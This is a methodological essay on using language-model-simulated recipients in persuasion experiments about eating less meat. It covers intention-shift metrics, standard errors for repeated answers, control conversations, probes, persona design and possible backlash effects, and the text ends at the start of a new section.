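Larger models answer more consistently when the response options are presented differently. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated 32 million answers to political surveys with ten models, including the three Llama sizes from the meat study. They presented the options in full or with letters, and in the original or reversed order, and measured how often a simulated person's answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 1 to 3 billion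 parameters scored .18, those with 7 or 8 billion .49, and those with 32 to 70 billion .74. These figures are for restricted choice, which limits the model to valid options, as in the meat study.

Restricted choice was also among the best of the eight methods tested for predicting individual people's answers. Having the model write out its reasoning before choosing did not consistently help. The poor agreement of the smallest models is a good reason to rely on the 70B results, regardless of the smaller models' alphas.

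The format of the scale also affects the answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents gave smoother distributions when they could name any number from 0 to 100 than when they had to choose a multiple of ten. Their average was too low in both formats. The order of the questions may also matter. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tests for such effects with pairs of related questions, such as whether Tony Blair is honest and whether Gordon Brown is. In the meat questionnaire, if both questions are in the same prompt, a Recipient that has just agreed that a good steak is without comparison might be less inclined to say that it intends to eat less red meat.

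### What repeating and rewording can repair

Averaging repeated answers to the same question reduces random error but not bias from the question's wording. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the wording raises all of them by half a point, averaging ten answers reduces the random error to about 0.19 but leaves the average half a point too high. If the bias stays the same throughout the conversation, subtracting an early score from a later one removes it. But the bias may change, for example when answers approach the top of the scale and have no room left to rise.

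Rewording deals with part of this problem. *Measuring the Machine* used between 6 and 20 versions of each question and combined the results, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the options for half of its samples. A team repeating the meat study could do both without making more requests. Instead of asking the same question ten times, the program could use five wordings, each with the options in both orders. One of the five should be the original wording, so that the team can still compare its results with human ones.

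It would also be worth adding a statement that points the other way, such as "I intend to go on eating as much meat as I do now." All three intention statements point in the same direction, so a Recipient that answers 6 to everything looks consistent. If it also answered 6 to the added statement, it would contradict its other answers.

When a team compares two ways of talking about meat, it should also check that the better one does better under every wording of the question. Thousands of simulated answers to one wording can make a tiny difference statistically significant, even if another wording would reverse it. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test that accounts for this variation.

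Repeating or rewording the question does not make a Recipient's answers as varied as those of a human sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told the models to avoid the known biases and also showed them real people's answers as examples, but neither method closed the gap. More information about the person may help somewhat. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated respondents built only from demographic facts gave answers clustered near the middle on a question about investment risk, while those built from a real person's other survey answers came closer to the human distribution. Both groups were still less risk-averse than the people they simulated.

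## Calculating the change in intention across rounds

The questionnaire yields an intention score for the Recipient in every round. The simplest measure of persuasion is the intention shift, which is a later score minus an earlier one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the shift can range from −6 to +6, and a positive shift means the Recipient now states a stronger intention to eat less meat. The trajectory is the whole series of scores from one conversation. A Recipient with the trajectory 2.0, 2.3, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0 has an intention shift of +1.0 from the first round to the last.

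Studies that cover many claims need one more step, because the Persuader argues for some claims and against others. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, multiply the change by −1 when the Persuader argues against a claim, so that a positive number always means success. The meat study doesn't need this step, because a rise in intention is always a success.

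### Where to start counting

Dementaviciute and colleagues measure the change in score from the first round to the last. The first questionnaire comes after the Persuader's opening message, so this measure omits that message's effect and can rank two Persuaders in the wrong order. Suppose a Recipient would score 2.0 before any messages. Persuader A opens with the price of the stew, which raises the score to 3.0, and its later messages have no effect. Persuader B's opening has no effect, but its next four messages raise the score to 2.6. A has moved the Recipient by 1.0 and B by 0.6, but the measured change is 0 for A and 0.6 for B.

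The omission can also make a Persuader look more effective than it was. If an opening lecture annoys the Recipient and lowers its score from 2.0 to 1.3, a Persuader that then brings the score back to 2.0 is credited with +0.7, even though the score is no higher than it was before the lecture.

Opening messages probably do matter this much, since Bozdag and colleagues found the first two messages so influential. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that models' stated beliefs changed early in persuasion conversations of up to ten rounds.

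The remedy is to give the Recipient the questionnaire before the Persuader says anything. With a fixed Recipient, this baseline depends only on the persona and the setting, so a team can measure it thoroughly once and use it for every Persuader. Subtracting it from each Persuader's final score doesn't change their ranking, but subtracting the round-one score can, because each Persuader has already influenced that score.

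When the baseline is measured, the prompt contains no conversation, so the Recipient has nothing to write notes about. Part of the difference between the baseline and round one could come from adding the conversation and notes to the prompt. A simple precaution would be to have the other person say something neutral first, such as "Is this seat free?", and to measure the baseline after that. The round-one questionnaire is still worth keeping, because the difference between it and the baseline is the best estimate of the opening message's effect.

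### Points gained and room left

Suppose one Recipient moves from 2.33 to 3.33, a shift of +1.00, and another moves from 5.67 to 6.33, a shift of +0.67. The first moved further. But it had 4.67 points of room above it, and the second had only 1.33. Dividing each shift by the room left on the scale gives

1.00 / (7 − 2.33) = 0.21 and 0.67 / (7 − 5.67) = 0.50,

and now the second Recipient comes out ahead.

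Bozdag and colleagues use this calculation on their five-point scale. When a score falls, they divide by the distance to the bottom of the scale instead, so the result always lies between −1 and +1.

That rule for falls can bias the average room-adjusted shift when scores contain random error. For example, a Recipient might start at 2.33 and not really change, but have a final score that is a third of a point too high in half of the conversations and a third of a point too low in the other half. The raw shifts average zero, but the room-adjusted shifts are +0.07 and −0.25, which average −0.09. For a Recipient that starts at 5.67, the same error produces an average of +0.09. Noise alone can therefore make persuasion seem to have backfired on a stubborn persona and worked on a willing one. The adjustment is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. A Recipient that starts at 6.67 needs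 only one more point on one of the three questions to reach 7, which counts as complete persuasion.

The raw shift is better when every Persuader faces the same Recipients from the same baseline, or when a team wants to compare its result with a human trial that reports scale points. The room-adjusted shift is more useful for comparing Recipients, or claims, with different starting points, which is why Bozdag and colleagues adopted it. It assumes that closing half of the remaining gap is the same achievement wherever the Recipient starts. That may not hold for eating meat, since someone at 6 may need only a recipe, while someone at 2 first has to want to change. Reporting both versions along with the starting scores lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on which one is used.

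### What happens between the first score and the last

If a Recipient's intention scores are 3.0, 2.6, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.0, the change from first to last is zero, the same as if the Recipient had answered 3.0 every time. But this Recipient lost 0.6 points over the first three rounds and then regained them. Adding up the changes from round to round (−0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.3) also gives zero, because the sum always equals the last score minus the first.

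The result also depends on when the conversation stops. After three rounds, the same Persuader would score −0.6, and a team would conclude that its approach backfires. At a real lunch the colleague may well leave after three rounds, so the dip is itself an important result for someone developing ways of talking about meat. Ahnert and colleagues saw a similar fall and recovery in their more stubborn persona.

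Summarising a dip by its lowest score and the round in which it occurred usually exaggerates the dip, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If a Recipient's true score is 3.0 throughout and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest of five measurements will average about 2.77. A team can avoid this by using half of its conversations to find the lowest round and the other half to measure the size of the fall in that round.

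Averaging trajectories over many conversations can also mislead. Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 while a model argued with them, and sorted the trajectories into two groups. On average, the 44 people in one group ended up 4 points closer to the model's position, and the 40 in the other ended up 44 points closer. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group, so it is worth plotting a few dozen individual trajectories before interpreting the average.

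### Ten answers are not ten people

If a team runs 200 conversations with one persona and gives the final questionnaire ten times in each, it has 2,000 scores. But the ten scores from each conversation are not independent, because they all depend on how that conversation happened to go.

This affects the standard error, which indicates how far an average is likely to be from the value that endless repetition would give. With n conversations and k answers in each, the standard error of the average shift from a fixed baseline is

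√(B/n + W/(n × k)),

where B is the variance between conversations and W is the variance among repeated answers within one. If both are 0.25, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/2,000), or 0.037. Someone who treats all 2,000 scores as independent would calculate √(0.5/2,000), or 0.016. An average shift of 0.05 would then be more than three standard errors from zero and look like firm evidence. In fact it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

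Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated model answers. Here ρ is 0.5 and the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 scores give about as much information as 364 independent ones.

The easiest way to get this right is to average the ten scores and treat each conversation as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for language model tests in general. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

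The formula also shows where extra computing is best spent:

| Conversations | Answers in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.027 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.025 |

Increasing the number of answers per conversation from ten to a hundred barely reduces the uncertainty, because what remains comes from differences between conversations. Doubling the number of conversations reduces it far more, even with half as many answers in each.

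With an open model such as Llama, a team can avoid collecting repeated answers by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, as Miller suggests. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the expected answer is 2.3, with no sampling error. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the answers identical. The model would then answer 2 every time, and the data would not show the 30 percent chance of a 3.

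When several simulated people talk to one another, they can't each be counted as a separate observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Afterwards, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed more than those of copies that had received the same instructions but never talked. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each group of eight as one observation. A team that put eight Recipients at one canteen table would also have to count them as one observation.

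Counting each group as one observation can leave very little data. Zheng and colleagues ran one of their checks with three groups in each of two conditions. There are only 20 ways to assign six groups to two conditions with three in each, so even if every group in one condition scored higher than every group in the other, the two-sided p-value would be 0.10, however many questions each copy answered.

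### Two personas are not a population

The standard error of 0.037 applies to one persona. It measures how precisely the team has estimated the change in intention when this Persuader talks to this described man, and running 20,000 conversations would make only that estimate more precise. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, makes a similar point about repeated answers to one prompt.

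To draw conclusions about people who eat in canteens, a team needs many personas, and the standard error must then include the differences between them. Suppose average shifts differ from persona to persona with a standard deviation of 0.8. With two randomly chosen personas, these differences alone give a standard error of 0.8/√2, or 0.57, however many conversations the team runs. With 50 personas and eight conversations each, 400 in total, the standard error is about 0.12. Even the two-persona calculation doesn't apply to the Mannheim personas, because the researchers chose them as opposite extremes rather than at random. And 50 personas would still represent only the people whom the model can imitate.

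If two Persuaders talk to the same 50 personas, the team should subtract one result from the other within each persona and then average the differences. Some personas are easier to persuade than others, whichever Persuader they talk to, and the subtraction removes this variation. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.5, the subtraction halves the variance of the comparison.

Claims about language models in general face the same shortage, because a test of whether newer models persuade better has only as many observations as models. *GYROval* warns that standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time.

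### What else could have moved the score

A rise from the baseline does not show that the arguments caused it. The Recipient may have answered differently because its prompt had become longer, because it had been writing in character for five rounds, or because the conversation had made the desired answer clear. Control conversations help to separate these explanations. They should use the same Recipient, questionnaire and number of rounds as the persuasion conversations, with messages of similar length.

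One possible control for the meat study is a conversation about something unrelated, such as holidays. Moore and colleagues had some of their human participants rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" while discussing whether dogs are better than cats. If the intention score rises by 0.8 points after persuasion and by 0.3 after the conversation about holidays, only 0.5 points can be attributed to talking about meat.

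The experiment with the eight copies suggests that this correction could be large. Conversation increased the change in the copies' personality answers by about 0.92 points, summed over five traits, in each of two scenarios. When Zheng and colleagues had copies write just as much without a partner, the change increased by 0.69 points in one scenario and 0.71 in the other, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The remaining difference could be due to chance. But their measure adds up changes in either direction, so it also counts random scatter, which would average out in an intention shift.

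The content of the control conversation needs some care. Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27 percent of political questions after reading long political texts that took sides but weren't presented as persuasion. A control chat about a holiday on an organic farm might similarly change the intention to eat less meat. *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier judgements in a conversation affect a model's later ones, compares one-sided histories both with no history and with a history split evenly between "yes" and "no". Including the even split separates the effect of the history's content from the effect of having a history.

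A second control keeps the topic and removes the arguments. Moore and colleagues use a naive persuader that only repeats "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. In the canteen it would say "You should eat less meat" five times. If this changes the Recipient's intention as much as a good argument about cost does, the score reflects compliance with a request, and a team can't use it to compare arguments. Some simulated recipients fail this test.

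It also helps to have the Persuader argue the opposite side. Suppose arguments for eating less meat shift the score by +0.9, and arguments for eating as much as ever shift it by −0.3. Half the difference between these, 0.6, is the effect of the argument's direction. Their average, +0.3, is a drift towards eating less meat that occurs whichever side the Persuader takes. A model might drift like this because it learned in training that eating less meat is the approved answer.

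This comparison is fair only if the Recipient has equal room to move both ways. A Recipient at 2.33 can rise by 4.67 points but fall by only 1.33. Moore and colleagues solve this with mirrored starting points. In one of their pairs, a simulated recipient's belief that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 0.01 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired recipient started at 0.99, heard the case against, and stayed at 0.99. On the meat scale, the mirror image of 2.33 is 5.67. But the Mannheim Recipients get their starting scores from their personas, so to mirror a score without changing the person, a team would have to state the Recipient's initial opinion in the prompt.

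These controls are less expensive than they sound. With a fixed Recipient, one set of control conversations serves for every Persuader in the comparison.

### Finding the turning point without a questionnaire

If transcripts contain no questionnaires, a team could ask another language model to read the conversation and judge which message changed the Recipient's mind. It could also use a model's judgments to check the questionnaire. How accurate these judgments are depends on the question. Bozdag and colleagues gave three models pairs of arguments that people had already rated and asked which was more persuasive. The models were right 49 to 55 percent of the time, which is about chance. But when GPT-4o only had to label a recipient's final message as supporting, opposing or neutral, its label matched the recipient's own score in 95 percent of conversations about matters of opinion and 87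 percent of those about false claims.

It is therefore better to ask a judge model what position the Recipient expresses after each reply than to ask which message was decisive. The judge should see the transcript only up to that reply, so that the ending can't influence its answer. Even then, three labels can miss small changes. The man in the canteen moved from 2 to 3, and a judge could reasonably label him as opposed both times.

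Linear probes take the information from inside a model. As a model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant, it then calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

which here is the estimated probability that the persuasion succeeded. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, fitted the weights on roughly 100 invented conversations that ended in success and 100 that ended in failure. They used activations from Llama 3.2 3B as it read the transcripts, and calculated p after every turn. The model that supplies the activations therefore need not be the one that took part in the conversation.

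In conversations between people about giving to charity, which lasted about 20 turns, the probe predicted the outcome best around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. In conversations between language models, it predicted best only in the last one or two turns. When asked directly, the same Llama model predicted best at about the same points as the probe, but the probe is much faster once the activations are available.

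Those peaks show where the outcome becomes detectable in the text, which may be after the person decided. The probe also responded to friendliness. In one conversation where the person refused to donate, the estimated probability of success dropped at the refusal, then rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. Simulated Recipients tend to be polite, so this error would be a serious problem in the canteen conversations. Jaipersaud and colleagues had too few failed conversations and used GPT-4.1 to generate more, so in the charity data the probe may partly be detecting the difference between human and generated text.

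The most practical alternative for a new study may be the method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, a program copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question for the recipient, reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and then discards the copy. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If these are 0.30 and 0.65 after one round and 0.45 and 0.50 after the next, the score rises from −0.35 to −0.05. A sampled answer could easily miss this change, because "no" is the more likely answer both times.

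Liu and colleagues developed their questions to train persuaders, and one asks whether the recipient has become more open to the proposal than before. The answer already measures change, so subtracting one round's score from the next gives the difference between two changes. To measure intention, a team should ask whether the Recipient intends to eat less red meat, both before the first message and after every reply.

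## Recipients built to be hard or easy to persuade

The Recipients in the Mannheim study get their opinions from two personas. Ahnert and colleagues wrote them to represent the people most and least likely to respond to an appeal to eat less meat:

| | Easy to persuade | Hard to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Younger woman, lives in the city, high income, high education | Older man, lives in the countryside, low income, limited education |
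| Values | Self-transcendence, openness to change, encouraging empathy towards animals | Self-enhancement, conservation, discouraging empathy towards animals |
| Personality | Open, conscientious | Conservative, careless |

Self-transcendence is concern for other people and for nature, and self-enhancement is the pursuit of status and success. Psychologists use "conservation" here to mean valuing tradition and security, not protecting wildlife. A language model given only the word might misread it and play a nature lover, so a persona should define the value.

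Education appears in the paper's descriptions of the two people but not in its list of traits, so anyone repeating the study should check the published prompts for it. Neither description mentions how much meat the person eats or how much they enjoy it, whereas the description of the man in the canteen states that he likes meat. If the prompts contain only the listed traits, the model has to infer the Mannheim man's tastes from his age, address and values.

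Ahnert and colleagues chose the traits from two reviews of research on eating less meat. *Strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Harguess, Crespo and Hong, 2020) reviews experiments, and *Towards reduced meat consumption* (Kwasny, Dobernig and Riefler, 2022) covers intervention studies from 2001 to 2019. Ahnert and colleagues call both reviews meta-analyses, a term for studies that combine the results of many others into a single estimate. However, both are titled as systematic literature reviews, which collect studies methodically but often don't combine the numbers.

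Kwasny and colleagues also write that researchers knew a good deal about why people eat meat and what stops them from cutting down, but much less about which measures change their behaviour. The evidence is therefore better on who eats a lot of meat than on who resists persuasion, and the personas are supposed to differ in how easily they are persuaded.

### Varying the traits separately

The two personas differ in every trait, so a difference between their results can't be traced to any one trait. For example, the man's low intention might come entirely from the line about empathy towards animals, and his income might make no difference.

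Income is the most doubtful trait. In *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*, a summary of research on newspaper opinion pieces, Faunalytics, a non-profit that summarises research for animal advocates, recommends aiming such pieces at young, liberal, educated readers with low incomes. The easy persona fits this description except for her high income. However, *Predictors of Meat Reduction*, a study of Slovenian adults, began with the hypothesis that people with higher incomes would be more likely to report cutting down on meat. Both could be right, because people who cut down of their own accord may differ from people who respond to an article.

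The table contains ten traits if each pair of opposites counts as one. Combining them in every possible way would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, personas. A smaller first step is to treat demographics, values and personality as three blocks and combine the easy and hard versions of each, which gives eight personas. Running 50 conversations per persona makes 400, as many as the Mannheim team ran with one model.

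A team would find the effect of values by comparing the four personas with easy values to the four with hard ones. Suppose the average intention shift is 0.9 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The effect of values is then 0.6, and demographics and personality can't explain it because they are the same in both groups. The design can also show whether the effect of one block depends on another. If the difference is 1.0 among the older rural men and 0.2 among the younger city women, the average is still 0.6, but values matter mainly for the men.

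A second study could then separate the traits within the block that matters most. To separate all ten traits from the start, a team can use a fractional factorial design, a standard method for choosing a small, balanced set of trait combinations. With 32 personas chosen this way, the team could estimate each trait's effect without confusing it with an interaction between any two others.

Every persona in such a study should mention every trait. If a description of an older man from the countryside leaves out his values, the model will fill in whatever values usually go with such a man. *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* removed parts of its agents' identities one at a time and found that minor changes significantly altered the outcome. After some of the removals, agents that still had a political affiliation began to form ties with the other party. Because minor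 changes can have such effects, a team should also write several versions of each persona, or it may mistake the effect of one phrase for the effect of a trait.

### What happened over five rounds

With the 70B model, the hard Recipient's intention to eat less meat was much lower than the easy one's, as Ahnert and colleagues expected. It also varied more between conversations. The hard Recipient's average intention fell over the first rounds, which surprised the authors. After about the third round, the average rose for both Recipients.

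The fall was weaker with the smaller models, and their hard Recipient's intention was steadier over time. Their easy Recipient's intention rose more sharply in round four, especially with the 8B model. The smaller models' answers also varied much more than the 70B model's.

The authors published these results as plots, without a table of averages or a statistical test of the fall. Readers can see the direction of each change but can only estimate its size. A test would be simple, since each conversation has a score for every round. They could subtract the first score from the third in each of the 200 conversations and check whether the average difference is reliably below zero.

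The large gap between the two personas is weak evidence about persuasion. It mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions, because a model playing a man with no sympathy for animals should score low on questions about eating less meat. The fall is more interesting, since nothing in the persona obviously requires it.

### Was the fall a backlash?

Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the fall could be a backlash against the attempt to persuade. They add that researchers have observed this pattern in people, and cite a 2015 meta-analysis. The canteen man might have been mildly willing to try the stew, then become less willing because he felt pushed when his colleague brought up his blood pressure.

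That source does not show a fall over several rounds followed by a recovery. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants to test whether health messages persuade better as stories than as facts and arguments. Stories had a small advantage (a correlation of .063, or about 0.4 percent of the variance). Every study exposed people to the message only once, so none could have found a change over several rounds. Shen and colleagues call the lack of research on repetition a "glaring gap" and write that repeating a story might make it more effective or make it backfire.

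Some of the individual results are negative, which can happen without any backlash. In one comparison, a story about breast cancer screening had a correlation of −.284 with persuasion. The comparison group had read a message without a story, so the negative correlation means only that the story was less persuasive than the other message. Both groups might have become more willing to go for screening.

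Graça et al. (2026) provide better evidence that appeals about meat can backfire. They ran an experiment with a representative sample of 1,070 British meat eaters. Some participants received practical suggestions for eating less meat, some were asked to reflect on whether their meat eating conflicted with their concern for the environment, some received both and some received neither. The practical suggestions made people less willing to cut down. Both the suggestions and the reflection task increased reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed. So the bean chilli recipe in the canteen conversation could be what puts the man off, even though it sounds like the friendliest part.

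This makes a backlash plausible but doesn't show that one happened in the simulation. The experiment compared groups after a brief intervention and did not follow anyone through a conversation.

A simpler explanation for the fall is that the model has written more of the man's character by the third questionnaire, which could lower his score even if nobody pressured him. At the first questionnaire, the transcript contains only the Persuader's opening message. By the third, it also contains two replies in which the man talks about his long shifts and his Sunday roast. Each objection makes another low answer more likely, just as an earlier score would if it stayed in the prompt.

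Alternatively, the first score may have been too high. A cheerful opening about cheap stew might raise the Recipient's intention for one round before it drops back to where it would have been anyway. The Mannheim team's data can't rule this out because the team did not use the questionnaire before the conversation.

The arguments may not have caused the later rise. A model may play a stubborn man for three rounds and then drift back towards its usual agreeable responses. The average rose in both personas and all three models, which is consistent with a general tendency to give way, but also with arguments that take a few rounds to work.

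The Persuader may also have asked for less as the conversation went on. If it started with "give up red meat" and ended with "one lentil lunch a month", the man could agree without having changed his mind. The intention statements don't specify how much less meat he intends to eat, so his score would rise whether he agreed to the large request or the small one. The transcripts would show whether the requests got smaller.

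### Using the threat-to-freedom questions

The Mannheim questionnaire already includes four statements that could help settle the matter. They measure whether the Recipient feels its freedom is under threat. Three are accusations that the Persuader applied pressure, tried to choose the Recipient's diet for it, or endangered its freedom to choose. The fourth is only that the Persuader tried to influence the Recipient and what it eats.

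Ahnert and colleagues report how consistent the answers to these statements were and how they correlated with the other scales, but not how they changed from round to round. If the fall in intention was a backlash, the hard Recipient's threat score should rise over the same rounds, and intention should fall most in the conversations where threat rises most. If intention fell just as much in conversations where the threat score stayed flat, the model was probably just developing the character. The correlation between the two changes should use only the hard persona's conversations, because pooling both personas could produce a strong correlation from the gap between them.

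The statement about influence should be interpreted separately from the other three. It is true of every Persuader in the study, so a Recipient that agrees with it may be describing the conversation accurately without objecting to it. Agreement with the other three is closer to a complaint.

*Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (Spelt, Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) describes reactance as a state of anger combined with a perceived threat to freedom. The questionnaire has no item about anger, but the Recipient's private notes record the emotions that each message evoked, so a team could search the notes for irritation in the rounds where intention fell.

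Even a close match between threat and intention would leave some doubt, because one surly turn in the text could make the model answer both sets of questions more negatively. It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which the Persuader adds that the choice is the man's own in half of the conversations, and tells him that he really has to change in the other half. If backlash causes the fall in intention, the fall should be larger when he is told that he has to change.

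The team could also replace the Persuader with a colleague who asks the man what he likes to eat and why, without recommending anything. If his intention to eat less meat also falls in that conversation, pressure can't be the reason.

### Starting low and being hard to move

A person can have a low intention to eat less meat and still be easy to persuade. Suppose one Recipient starts at 2 and reaches 4 by the fifth round, while another starts at 5 and stays there. The second is harder to persuade, even though its score is higher throughout.

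The label "hard to persuade" covers both a low intention to eat less meat and resistance to persuasion. The Mannheim results clearly show that the man has a low intention, but his resistance is less certain because, with the 70B model, his intention was still rising when the conversation stopped. The woman's intention may also have changed less than it otherwise would have, because it started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

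A study that wants to measure resistance should vary the two properties separately, which takes four personas:

| | Gives way easily | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting intention | Has never thought about eating less meat, but will try anything once | Has heard all the arguments and is tired of them |
| Higher starting intention | Means to cut down and is looking for ideas | Has already cut down a little and won't discuss going further |

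The team should then give all four recipients the questionnaire before the conversation. If the two meant to start low both score about 2, a difference in how much their intention later changes reflects resistance. If one scores 2 and the other 3.5, the team needs to rewrite the descriptions before comparing the two.

Research with people has a similar ambiguity. Faunalytics' *Discouraging Red Meat Consumption Through Environmental Messaging* reports that people under 30, people with a degree and people who ate beef at most once a week found environmental messages more persuasive than other people did. The people who rarely ate beef may be more open to argument, or they may already have agreed with the messages.

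The persona can also affect which model looks most persuasive. In the meat test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the fifteen Persuaders ranked differently with each of the two personas, so a model's average over both may not show that it does well with only one.

### Telling the Recipient to resist

Researchers can also instruct a Recipient to resist persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this in a test where the Persuader has up to ten turns to get the Recipient to accept a harmless request. The Recipient plays one of five personalities, such as "resilient", "anxious" or "conflict-averse", and can accept or reject the request after each message. The conversation ends when it accepts, or after four rejections.

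Without the instruction to resist, the Recipient accepted almost every request, even though one of the five personalities is explicitly resilient. A word or two about character therefore seems to do little to counter a model's tendency to agree. The hard persona in the meat study has a longer description and clearly lowered the intention score, but this may again reflect the man's starting intention more than his resistance to persuasion.

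The instruction is also easy to miss. Dementaviciute and colleagues found it in the code the original researchers released, but it isn't in the prompt printed in the original paper. Someone who copied the printed prompt would have built a Recipient that was much easier to persuade, and might have concluded that every model is very persuasive.

The wording of such an instruction determines the result. "Be a little sceptical" and "never agree" will produce very different acceptance rates, and neither rate is evidence of how people would respond. Every Persuader succeeds if the instruction is too weak and fails if it is too strong, so in either case the test can't tell good Persuaders from bad ones.

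One remedy is to adjust the wording of the Recipient's instruction until it behaves like a known group of people. If 30 percent of human participants accept a request after reading a message, the team can strengthen or weaken the instruction until about 30 percent of the simulated conversations end in acceptance. The team then has to test the Recipient on messages not used for the adjustment, since it can match one acceptance rate and still be persuaded by different arguments than people are.

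Giving the Recipient specific reasons to resist is probably better than giving it a general order to resist. The man might have a wife who does the cooking, a bad memory of tofu and a brother who raises pigs. The Persuader can respond to these reasons, and a good response can succeed where a poor one fails. Under a general order, the Recipient resists both alike. Specific reasons take longer to write, though, and the researcher who invents them also decides which arguments will work. Taking them from interviews with real meat eaters would reduce the researcher's influence.

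### Personas as stereotypes

The hard persona is close to a caricature, partly by design. Ahnert and colleagues chose two extremes because any effect would be easiest to see there, and they recommend a broader and more nuanced range of personas for future work. They also cite earlier research in which language models "flatten" the attitudes of identity groups, making their members sound more alike than they are.

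Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, found the same problem in simulated persuasion. Compared with data from people, the political personas had roughly the right party leanings but differed too little within each group and reproduced stereotypes about its ideology. They then ran 1,080 conversations between agents with different personalities. The patterns agreed with theory, but the agents changed their beliefs more than people do.

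These two faults can partly cancel out. A stereotyped countryman starts with a lower intention to eat less meat than many real countrymen have, and an overresponsive model then raises that intention too much. His final score might look reasonable even though both the starting point and the change are wrong.

Stereotypes can also mislead a team about which arguments to use. If the model portrays an older rural man as thrifty and averse to city people, a Persuader that praises cheap local beans will do well with him. Real older rural men include keen gardeners, former cooks and people whose doctors have warned them against eating sausages, and an approach chosen for the stereotype could fail with most of them. Varying the persona's details (his work, his health, who cooks at home) would at least show whether an argument works on more than one version of him.

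### Which people resist appeals about meat

Studies of people suggest several traits that the Mannheim personas lack, including attachment to meat, which the questionnaire does measure. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) reports that an appeal to animal welfare increased the intention to buy plant-based alternatives only among people with a weaker attachment to meat. *Association of Meat Attachment with Intention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, a study of young adults, singles out dependence on meat, one part of that attachment, as something campaigns may need to address.

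A team could build attachment into the persona directly, for instance by giving the Recipient a real person's answers to the 20 attachment questions. The team should then stop using those questions as an outcome, because the Recipient could repeat the answers it was given.

Personality also matters. In the British experiment by Graça et al., the intervention backfired more strongly among people with antisocial tendencies, such as low empathy and little concern about whether their actions are moral. The hard persona's lack of empathy towards animals is a related but narrower trait, since someone can have it and still care about other people.

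Resistance also depends on the argument. *Maybe I Can't Cook, but It Doesn't Mean I Don't Care* (Chung, Russell and Hepper, 2026) reports that moral criticism of eating meat makes meat eaters defensive. The study of young adults cites research in which health and other self-interested motives influenced people's diets more than altruistic ones did. A man who cares about his own success and has little sympathy for animals may therefore resist an argument about factory farming but listen to one about his heart health. If the Persuader used only the factory farming argument, he would seem harder to persuade than he is.

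How people react to an appeal also depends on who makes it. In *Why meat-eaters reject calls for a meat-free diet*, Thürmer, Bamberg and colleagues (2026) had people read calls for a meat-free diet from either a vegan or a meat eater. The experiment included 383 people in Ukraine, 346 in Romania and 426 in Germany and Austria. Participants found the same criticism more threatening when it came from a vegan and thought less of the vegan, although the size of these effects differed between countries. But the messenger had no direct effect on which meal people chose from a hypothetical menu.

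Part of the hostility may be toward vegans as a group. In *Resistance to veganism*, Bağcı, Güvensoy and colleagues (2026) examined whether meat eaters see vegans as a threat to their traditions or moral standing, and concluded that such perceptions may weaken the intention to eat less meat. Neither Mannheim persona includes an opinion of vegans, so the model has to supply one.

The messenger experiment would be a demanding test for a simulated Recipient. The same Persuader could introduce itself as a vegan in half of the conversations and as a meat eater in the rest, and otherwise send identical messages. To match the human results, the Recipient would have to find the vegan more threatening and less likeable but choose the same lunch in both cases. That may be difficult for a model whose intention to eat less meat rises and falls with its liking for the Persuader.

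## Whether simulated recipients change their minds as people do

The most direct test of a simulated recipient is to give people and models the same conversation and compare how much their answers change. Ahnert and colleagues could compare their results only with published averages. Several other studies have compared people and models directly, though on topics such as climate change and social media.

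### People, their simulated twins and invented personas

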